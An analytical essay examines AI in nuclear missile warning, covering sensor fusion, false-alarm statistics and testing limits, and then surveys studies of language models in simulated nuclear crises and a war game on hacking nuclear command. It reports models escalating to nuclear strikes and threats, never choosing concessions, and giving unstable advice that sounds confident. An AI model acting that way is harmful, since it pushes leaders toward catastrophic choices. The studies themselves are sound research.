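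The fusion project is at a much earlier stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* for software to merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, give each alert a confidence score, and be able to send alerts to an analyst or an automated process. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the request to the strain that missile and drone attacks put on air-defence operators in recent wars. The request covers space and missile threats in general, so it doesn't establish that the Pentagon would use the software for nuclear warning.

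Sensors get far more money than the false-track filter, whose entire budget was $5.4 million. The Space Force requested $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to develop its next infrared warning satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, has said that AI will help people make key decisions but not replace them. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that his command has invited companies and universities to join research on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). One reason for slow progress, according to a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, is that much of the NC3 system was too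 old to run modern AI. Participants also knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add it.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further than official announcements, inferring from contracts and commanders' statements that the AI used to find targets in Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), however, the specialists Scharre and Depp describe nuclear uses as "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The two accounts may be compatible, because AI bought for conventional intelligence could end up informing nuclear warning.

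### What is known about Russia and China

Very little public evidence exists on Russian or Chinese use of AI in missile warning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody outside governments knows how any particular nation uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. The American false-track filter is close to an exception, since missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but Russia and China have announced nothing in comparable detail.

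The argument that Russia has put machine learning into its warning computers rests mainly on motive. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast with two former American arms-control officials, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. This fits Horowitz's view that insecure states have more reason to automate, since Russia has a weak satellite warning network and already has Perimeter, an old semi-automatic system. But neither the motive nor Perimeter shows that Russia uses machine learning in its warning computers.

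The best evidence on China comes from a political statement and a study of military procurement. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover warning or analysis. The procurement study, cited by AI Frontiers, found no requests about nuclear decisions, though it would not have captured secret work. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that states without such information would assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

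### What machine learning could improve

The false-track filter uses dozens of features that a single bright spot lacks, including motion, speed and altitude, according to Sodders. A sunlit cloud may briefly shine like a rocket motor, but it doesn't climb and accelerate like one. Because the software uses this extra information instead of raising the alarm threshold, it may cut false alarms without missing more attacks. An 80 per cent cut would leave operators with about 1,300 events a month, with 240 false ones for every real one. The reduction may not last, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, a Northrop Grumman director told C4ISRNET.

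Matching satellite and radar tracks is difficult because a satellite measures the direction and brightness of a plume, while a radar later finds a small object whose motor has stopped. To decide whether both detected the same missile, software estimates the missile's speed and heading at the end of its burn, calculates its path from there, and checks whether the radar object appeared in the right place at the right time. This is fairly simple for one missile, but ten plumes and ten radar objects can be paired in over 3.6 million ways. The Defense Innovation Unit says that existing tools struggle with objects that are close together. A learned model might use timing and past flights to discard most of the pairings quickly. A wrong match could be serious, because it can make two unrelated errors look like one confirmed missile.

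A model that has processed many recordings might also recognise a launch sooner, by comparing the first part of the burn with known infrared signatures. An earlier report would rest on less data, so the designers would have to choose between a report after 20 seconds and a more reliable one after 60. The New Republic describes a wish to act even earlier, before a missile has left the ground, which the American military calls "left of launch". Signs of preparation are much more ambiguous than a plume, as the KGB's experience with VRYAN showed.

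A more modest use of AI is predicting equipment faults. The Air Force keeps maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles in about 60 separate systems and wants an AI agent to bring them together, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A model could then learn which readings tend to precede a breakdown, so that crews could replace a part before it fails. Agahi suggests a similar check on warning sensors, where an odd pattern of readings could show that an alarm came from broken equipment. Such a check might have caught the stray digits of June 1980, although the ordinary comparison programs that NORAD installed afterwards could also catch them.

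After a nuclear attack, an order might have to travel over whatever radio links, satellites and cables still worked. Routing software could keep testing those links and send each message by the best remaining path, without having to judge whether the attack was real. Participants in the Federation's workshop also thought AI could help verify who had sent a signal. That is riskier, because an error could block a genuine order or pass on a false one. Codes already verify senders, and their behaviour is easier to prove.

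Scharre and Depp specifically mention continuing work on AI in NC3 in only one area, network defence. A program learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as a warning computer contacting an unfamiliar address. Staff can usually investigate such an alert calmly, but if the program could disconnect suspect machines by itself, a false alarm might cut off a working sensor during a crisis. Lin adds that software could assist the United States' continuous evaluation of staff who work with nuclear weapons by picking out items in their records for a human reviewer.

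### The case for adoption and Lin's test

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams went further in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021). They expected militaries to adopt AI in any case and argued that it could strengthen nuclear stability, partly by giving leaders better information. Depp and Scharre also saw opportunities in 2024, but they gave more weight to how poorly AI handles context and wanted nuclear-armed states to commit to human control of launches.

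None of the supporters of AI in missile warning proposes to let software order a launch, so objections to automatic retaliation don't apply to their proposals. They differ from sceptics mainly over how to weigh many small improvements against a rare and very large error. People who count all errors will probably favour a filter that removes thousands of false tracks, but those worried about a single convincing false attack will ask whether the filter makes that event less likely, which the monthly totals don't show.

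Lin tries to make the choice case by case. He considers an application of AI less risky the more of six conditions it meets:

- mistakes have small consequences;
- businesses are pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- the output can be compared with a known right answer;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

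Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions. The false-track filter meets them less well. Operators can usually find out later whether a missile flew, and Sodders says the filter will not disrupt the existing processing. But discarding a real missile's track would be a serious mistake, and operators would have little time to catch it. A program that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way fails almost every condition because the stakes are highest, it has no commercial equivalent, its judgment must be reviewed within minutes, and there are no past attacks to check it against.

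Lin doesn't add the conditions into a score, because they measure different things. This is sensible, but it leaves the hard cases to judgment. Meeting five conditions would be little reassurance if an application could still start a war by mistake. His test also has to be combined with a comparison that the Federation recommends, between the proposed AI and simpler changes that might achieve the same result. The case for AI in a given task is strongest when it outperforms both the present officers and computers and alternatives such as a second radar or a better telephone line.

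### How likely an alarm is to be real

The value of fusion depends on how the sensors' errors are related. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one out of every thousand periods without an attack.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

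chance of attack after an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of attack before the alarm, d is the chance that a real attack causes an alarm, and f is the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. With the numbers above, p × d is 0.00000099 and (1 − p) × f is about 0.001. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is the first figure divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.00099, or about 0.1 per cent. The sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks, yet about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false because periods without an attack are far more common.

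If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that both detect a real attack is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same peaceful period is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. With these values as d and f, the formula gives a chance of about 50 per cent that an attack is real when both sensors raise an alarm, roughly 500 times the chance after one alarm.

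Next suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects both. The chance of such a shared false alarm is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001 per period. Each sensor's other false alarms have a chance of 0.00099, so the chance that they coincide by accident is 0.00099 × 0.00099, or 0.00000098. The two add up to 0.00001098. With this value for f, the formula gives about 8 per cent.

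Counting cases over a billion such periods gives the same answers.

| Situation | Real attacks with these alarms | Peaceful periods with these alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two alarms, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | 10,980 | 8% |
| One alarm, prior chance of attack one in 1,000 | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% |

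### When fusion helps and how shared software defeats it

Fusion helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. The shared fault in the illustration causes only one false alarm in 100, but it causes more than nine in ten of the cases in which both sensors give a false alarm. Engineers would therefore gain little by making each sensor much more accurate unless they also fixed this fault. Even if they eliminated every other false alarm, two alarms would still imply only about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

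Software can create a shared fault even where the sensors are physically different. If one program processes the satellite and radar data and matches them, an error in it can produce two wrong reports that agree, which would look to officers like the independent confirmation that dual phenomenology is meant to provide. Machine learning can cause the same problem less visibly, since two separately built models may share training recordings, a simulator or an engineer's mistaken label.

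Space Operations Command says FORGE will support the older infrared satellites and several new groups in different orbits. More viewing angles should help with errors such as the reflections that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. But if all the satellites depend on the same processing software, a fault in it could affect the data from all of them, so agreement among the satellites would not be independent confirmation of a launch. The ground radars are a better safeguard, as long as their data reach the officers by a separate path.

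Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have accepted the simulated attack of November 1979, because a realistic exercise supplies every reading that a real attack would. He is right if the AI received only the simulated data, but software that also had the direct sensor feeds could have rejected the warning, as officers outside NORAD did. The example is therefore a stronger argument for keeping separate feeds than for keeping AI out of data fusion.

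Requiring agreement also increases the risk of missing a real attack, as it would in Lowther and McGiffin's design. In the illustration, a rule that requires alarms from both sensors would miss about 2 per cent of real attacks instead of 1. A fusion program can reduce this problem by treating a sensor's silence as weak evidence against an attack if the sensor was out of position, and as strong evidence if it had a clear view. This depends on detecting which sensors are working, so fault detection may contribute more to good fusion than a better classifier.

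### Why a crisis makes false alarms more believable

The last row of the table represents a crisis. If leaders think the chance of attack in the period has risen to one in a thousand, a single alarm implies about a 50 per cent chance that the attack is real. This probability is higher because they already considered an attack more likely, not because the sensor has improved, and a leader who reasons this way makes no logical error.

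Nobody can measure the starting probability of an attack, because there have been too few nuclear crises to count how often they end in one. An estimate of one in a thousand is therefore a judgment formed under fear and pressure. If the true figure is still one in a million, a leader who starts from one in a thousand will overestimate the chance of attack by a factor of about 500 after one alarm.

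False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as forces move, operators change radar settings and missiles fly in a conventional war. If the sensor's false alarm rate rises tenfold, to one in a hundred, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, even with the higher starting estimate of the chance of attack. A system that keeps using its peacetime error rate would therefore overstate the danger in a crisis.

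Fusing sensor data with intelligence reports can make this worse, because the same evidence may be counted twice. Suppose the software raises its score because of intelligence that enemy forces are on alert. An officer sees the high score, remembers the same intelligence, and becomes even more worried. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to record where data came from, which could help an officer notice the overlap. A simpler protection is to show the sensor evidence separately from the estimate of political danger, so that people can combine the two only once.

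### Training for attacks that have never happened

Engineers have plenty of data on missiles. C4ISRNET reports that the false-track filter was trained on real-world data, and test launches and regional wars supply more every month. Engineers have to rely on simulations only for a large nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles would be in flight, links would be jammed, and nuclear explosions would have dazzled or destroyed sensors.

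A simulator contains its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would attack and how the sensors would respond. A model trained on it may learn these beliefs, along with accidental features of the simulation. For instance, if simulated missiles produce cleaner tracks than real ones, the model may treat a messy real attack as noise. If engineers test the model with the same simulator, it can score almost perfectly because the test and the training data rest on the same assumptions. A simulator built by a separate team would be a better test, and old false alarms could be replayed through both simulators.

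Real recordings also go out of date. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the Space Force had retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepared to field a new warning network. A satellite in low orbit records a plume from closer up while moving fast, against a quickly changing background, so a filter trained on recordings from satellites in high, fixed positions may not work as well on its data. A new enemy missile with an unfamiliar motor creates the same difficulty.

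A person can also fail when conditions change, but may notice that something looks strange. Many classifiers can answer only "missile" or "not a missile", even for an object unlike anything in their training data. Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far a new signal lies from the training data and refers distant ones to an operator. The check would not flag a false attack that closely resembles the simulated attacks in the training data.

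### What a confidence score means

The Defense Innovation Unit wants a confidence score on alerts, and a good one would be useful. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the alerts marked 90 per cent turn out to be correct. However, a score that is well calibrated in the laboratory can still be badly wrong in operation.

Suppose engineers train a filter on equal numbers of real and false tracks, a common way to give it enough real examples. On that mixture, tracks marked 99 per cent are real 99 times out of 100, so a 99 per cent score multiplies the odds that a track is real by 99. In operation, false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1, according to Sodders's figures. The score therefore raises the odds from 1 to 1,200 to 99 to 1,200, and an officer who read "99 per cent" on the screen would be looking at a track with only about an 8 per cent chance of being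 real.

Engineers can correct for this if they know the true mix of missile and non-missile signals, but that mix changes with the season, the satellites and the wars under way, and nobody knows it for nuclear attack. A warning display could instead report how much more likely a missile is to produce such a signal than other sources are. That figure describes the sensor and leaves people to debate the chance of war.

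### Why testing cannot prove a very rare error rate

If a program has a chance p of error in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that errors occur less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error. For one in a million they need three million, which would take more than 8,000 years if each trial were a day of live operation.

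The study of the false-track filter used more than 100,000 tracks and lost no real event, but if the tracks had the usual ratio of real to false, only about 83 of them were real. A filter that discarded 3.5 per cent of real missiles would have a 5 per cent chance of keeping all 83. The study may have included extra real tracks, which would make its result stronger. Even so, with five or six real events a month, it would take nearly half a century without a miss to show that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000.

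Shared faults are rarer, so they are harder to measure. In the earlier illustration, if each period lasts a day, a false alarm affects both sensors about once in 270 years. An operator could therefore see no such alarm for decades and still be unable to tell that system from one with fully independent sensors, although the chance that a double alarm is real differs between the two systems by a factor of six.

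Simulation can supply millions of trials overnight, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate. Earlier trials also count for less after a model is updated, because the changed model is partly new. FORGE's designers release software in frequent increments, which lets them repair faults quickly but leaves each version less time to build a record of reliability.

*US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, describes an unreleased Space Force report from January 2026. The report criticised the new satellite programme for an approach that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance" and warned that critical defects might appear only in orbit. By then 42 of a planned 154 satellites were in orbit, so the Space Force may be learning the network's faults while it comes to rely on it. The contractors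 say they are dealing with the causes.

Ordinary testing is still useful because it finds common errors with little effort and can show that a system is not good enough. For the rarest errors, engineers need arguments based on design features: a separate path for radar data, an old program running beside the new one, and a filter that lowers a track's priority instead of deleting it. Engineers can make these arguments without knowing the exact error rate.

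### Where the saved time would go

Processing accounts for only a small part of the delay in missile warning, which limits the extra time that supporters of AI expect it to give leaders. The Defense Innovation Unit wants results within five seconds, preferably two, but radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and officers need minutes to join a conference and brief the President. Satellites that track a missile after its motor stops could shorten the wait for confirmation with or without AI, because they would collect new data.

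If better data fusion saved a full minute, officers could use it to telephone a radar site, or the President could use it to ask questions. But commanders could also move bombers a minute earlier or feed the alert straight into an automated process. The extra minute allows more deliberation only if procedures reserve it for that purpose. Orders could, for example, forbid any irreversible step before a fixed point in the missile's flight, however early the warning came.

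Participants in the Federation's workshop noted that governments can gain decision time in other ways, some less risky than AI. Lin gives the example of a country that gives up its silo-based missiles and so no longer has to decide within minutes whether to launch them. He argues that the same warning software would then be much less dangerous, because a leader who received a false alarm could wait for it to be disproved. He leaves open whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

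## Language models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

Satellites and radars can show that missiles are in flight, but not what an opponent wants or how they will respond to a threat. Leaders rely on advisers to judge that, and a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, could help. In a crisis it could summarise hundreds of reports, predict an opponent's next move, or list possible responses with reasons for each. Its advice would be harder to check than a sensor warning, because people can usually find out later whether a missile flew, but not whether a private message would have worked better than a public threat.

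Advising leaders is also different from having the authority to launch. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He adds that language models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. But the best-known experiments, including his own, had the models play the leaders rather than advise them.

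### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

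Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

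In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side escalated to strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy cities.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
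| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but random accidents built into the game twice turned a lesser action into one.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had deadlines. Without them, it reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With them, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with deadlines. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes.

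The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower than 95 per cent. Payne's category of tactical use covers a tactical strike and every action ranked above it, and two of those actions are only threats. He mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to threats in its headline, but Payne reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in every game.

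### What the rules rewarded

Payne gave every action a hidden score, and each turn the side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap. Active conventional steps scored from 3 to 100, while a single tactical nuclear strike scored 450. A state that answered an all-out conventional attack with one such strike therefore led by 350 points. Nuclear combat also wore down both sides' forces, but the rules Payne describes included no penalty for civilian deaths.

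The models received information about how territory changed after each turn, but not these numbers. Under this rule, a concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much, which may partly explain why no model made one. Payne suggests instead that training makes surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as if it would ruin their reputation. His games can't distinguish between these explanations.

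The wording of the scenarios encouraged escalation too. In one, each side read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to pre-empt meant certain destruction. Every deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to such wording as well as to the time limit. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause. The descriptions of the leaders also influenced the models' responses. Gemini played one leader whose brief described him as unpredictable and dramatic, so it was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a tool.

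*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online forum post, criticises the accident rule, which gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up by one to three steps and never moved them down. Payne counted 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The post is right that GPT-5.2's two strategic wars are little evidence of its willingness to start one, although in one of them it had already chosen several tactical nuclear strikes. The accidents cannot explain most of the escalation, because the two sides together made about 650 choices.

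The post also points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This is compatible with Payne's figure of 95 per cent of games, because an average game contained about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching that level, 97 per cent of games would include at least one that did. The rate per game shows that restraint seldom lasted through a whole crisis, but it doesn't measure what a model would recommend if asked once.

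### Earlier games and human experts

In the best-known earlier experiment, five language models directed imaginary nations while another model described the consequences of their actions (Rivera et al., *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). A Stanford HAI brief on the study, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Payne thinks this method may also explain GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, but neither study changed a model's training to test this.

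Nuclear use was much rarer than in Payne's games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes violent and nuclear actions as rare outliers among mostly peaceful ones and cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models.

Researchers can call a model too aggressive only if they know what people would do in the same game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 107 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How they differed on the rest depended on the model, and the models' aggressiveness changed with whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or only state a team's actions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.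 The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no human rate to compare with Payne's 95 per cent.

### From leader to adviser

Two studies from August 2026 put models in a role closer to an adviser's. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they did not mention civilians.

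Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for recommendations in a wider range of situations. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and the researchers placed real nuclear-armed states in them. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common, reaching 22 per cent for one model.

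GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in Payne's games, with very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.2's position | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of a nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader of a nuclear power | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser; the enemy cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in varied crises | Under 2% of answers |

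The rows use different units, and Payne's include some threats, but the last two rows still differ too much to support any single statement about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. Making the model an adviser did not by itself produce restraint. In Touchent's test, the instructions made winning the goal and removed the danger of retaliation, whereas Jensen and colleagues' scenarios had no score to win.

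In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a similar effect in their own wargame. Two AI-led nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war while they set their own aims, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran only a few games of each version. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell whether the difference from Payne's results comes from this or from the lack of assigned goals.

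Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the models' training text. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about accepting defeat or ending a war, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's results give this explanation some indirect support. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, its launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent, perhaps because Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons differently, but five other models launched nearly every time in every language. The training text and the stated goal may both contribute, with the text supplying arguments for escalation and the goal determining whether a model uses them.

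Nothing was at stake for any of these models. Panda and Reddie accept such games as evidence about language models, but not about how frightened leaders would behave in a war. League and Dawson think AI players are still worth studying, because people and models may make future decisions together.

### Neglected options and second opinions

Supporters of using AI to advise leaders expect it to help them consider more possibilities. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. Panda and Reddie suggest using a language model in wargames as a "red team" assistant that helps human players work out how the enemy might respond. An AI assistant might also raise possibilities that junior officials would keep to themselves to protect their careers.

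There is only modest evidence that language models can identify neglected options. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" added and asked for an alternative. The models rejected the listed options in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control, 14 answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original question had offered only cooperation or refusal. But expert reviewers could match most of the 40 alternatives to a listed option. The models usually combined options or attached conditions, which can be useful, but they seldom proposed anything entirely new.

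The models did worse at checking a group's assumptions. Payne found that Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time. In one game, however, Claude was well ahead with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. An adviser with the same view would have reinforced a leader's overconfidence. The possibility of an accident is also one of the most important things for an adviser to raise in a nuclear crisis, but the models tended to treat an opponent's accidental escalation as deliberate, and no model told its opponent that its own had been unintended.

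A model's forecasts and lists of options are only indirect evidence that its advice improves decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how that advice affects people's choices.

### Short menus and persuasive reasons

A list of options can narrow a leader's choices as well as widen them. Jensen and colleagues' list did not include consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information, any of which might be the best response to an uncertain warning.

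The list may also depend on chance. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Repeating the question would reveal this instability but, as League and Dawson point out, not a bias that affects every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

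A well-written explanation can hide how weak a recommendation is. In a scenario where its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in an English run that launching carried "zero risk". In a Japanese run, it wrote that there was no reason to accept the moral harm of launching. Both answers sound considered, and a leader who read only one would not know that changing the language could reverse the advice. Summaries can mislead in a similar way if they omit a claim's source, as the KGB's reports for VRYAN did.

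Staff could guard against some of this by writing down their own options before consulting a model, running several models, and tracing each important claim to its source. These checks are practical in peacetime planning, but an attack would leave little time for them, and automation bias would make the first fluent answer harder to question.

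## Attacks and deception aimed at automated warning and command

Sunlight, a failed chip and a simulated attack shown on live screens caused the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. An adversary could also cause a failure deliberately by breaking into the computers that handle warnings and orders or feeding them false information. American officials have worried about this since the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into the nuclear command system. The film led President Reagan to order a review, and a 1984 directive warned that foreign countries were widely using technology to exploit electronic communications and computers.

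### A war game with a secret way in

Attacks on NC3 are rare and highly classified, so researchers can't learn from past cases how leaders would respond. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game instead. The researchers ran it between May 2018 and May 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, MIT and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts.

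Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, which was as strong as its nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State incited an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered striking first. Teams chose from a list of sixteen actions and described their plans in writing.

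Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams an exploit, a means of breaking into Other State's NC3. They told some teams that their own NC3 had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had an exploit against it. A team could have both, one or neither. The exploit had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but it was unknown how long the effect or the access would last. The vulnerability handout was worded almost identically.

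In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, and no team chose nuclear attack. The second produced these results:

| Teams in the second scenario | Number | Attacked Other State's NC3 | Chose nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| No exploit, with or without a vulnerability | 47 | Just over 30% | None |

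Based on the group sizes in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 21 and 11 per cent are about five teams and three. If having an exploit made no difference, the probability that all eight nuclear attacks would come from teams with an exploit would be about 4 in 1,000. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it rests on eight teams. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is about two teams, too few to show that a vulnerability made teams with an exploit more careful.

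Schneider and colleagues attribute the attacks on NC3 largely to overconfidence. Players relied on their own exploit but often assumed they could repair their own vulnerability, although they had read in the handout that it was unclear how. Some teams without an exploit planned to use one anyway, but a cyberattack on nuclear command was one of the sixteen actions on the form, so they may have inferred that it was possible. The teams with an exploit had also read that it would probably work, so part of their confidence came from the instructions.

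### Using access before it disappears

Players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Many also considered it less likely to escalate the crisis than other options, because it was covert. But players often used it as part of a larger attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only 4 did not use it.

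The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call one source of this pressure the cyber commitment problem. A driver in a game of chicken gains by showing that he has thrown away his steering wheel, but an attacker who reveals secret access to a network lets the defender close it. The access is therefore useful mainly for carrying out an attack, and only while it lasts. If each day of a crisis carried a 10 per cent chance that the defender would find and close the gap, an attacker who waited a week would have less than an even chance of still having access. The attacker also has a reason to send aircraft and missiles while the defender's weapons are disabled. If the exploit then fails, the defender can still launch and can see that its nuclear forces are under attack.

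The game offered little evidence that a defender who feared such an exploit would strike first, before losing control of his weapons, as many theorists had expected. No team's written plan linked nuclear use to fear of its own vulnerability. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it had restrained their nuclear use, and some doubted that their weapons would work at all.

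Many teams instead tried to work around the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to a machine. One team planned to have commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and to tell Other State about the plan. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The sixteen listed actions didn't include delegation or automation, so the evidence comes from the written plans and doesn't show how common the choice was. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did delegate launch authority in some circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note.

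Most teams with an exploit attacked the other side's NC3 in the second scenario, and at least one team had decided to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. If teams of these two kinds had faced each other, an attack that many players thought relatively safe could have started a nuclear war. Announcing the decision to retaliate might have deterred the attack, but only if the other side had believed it. The game could not test this because each team made one move against a written scenario, with no live opponent.

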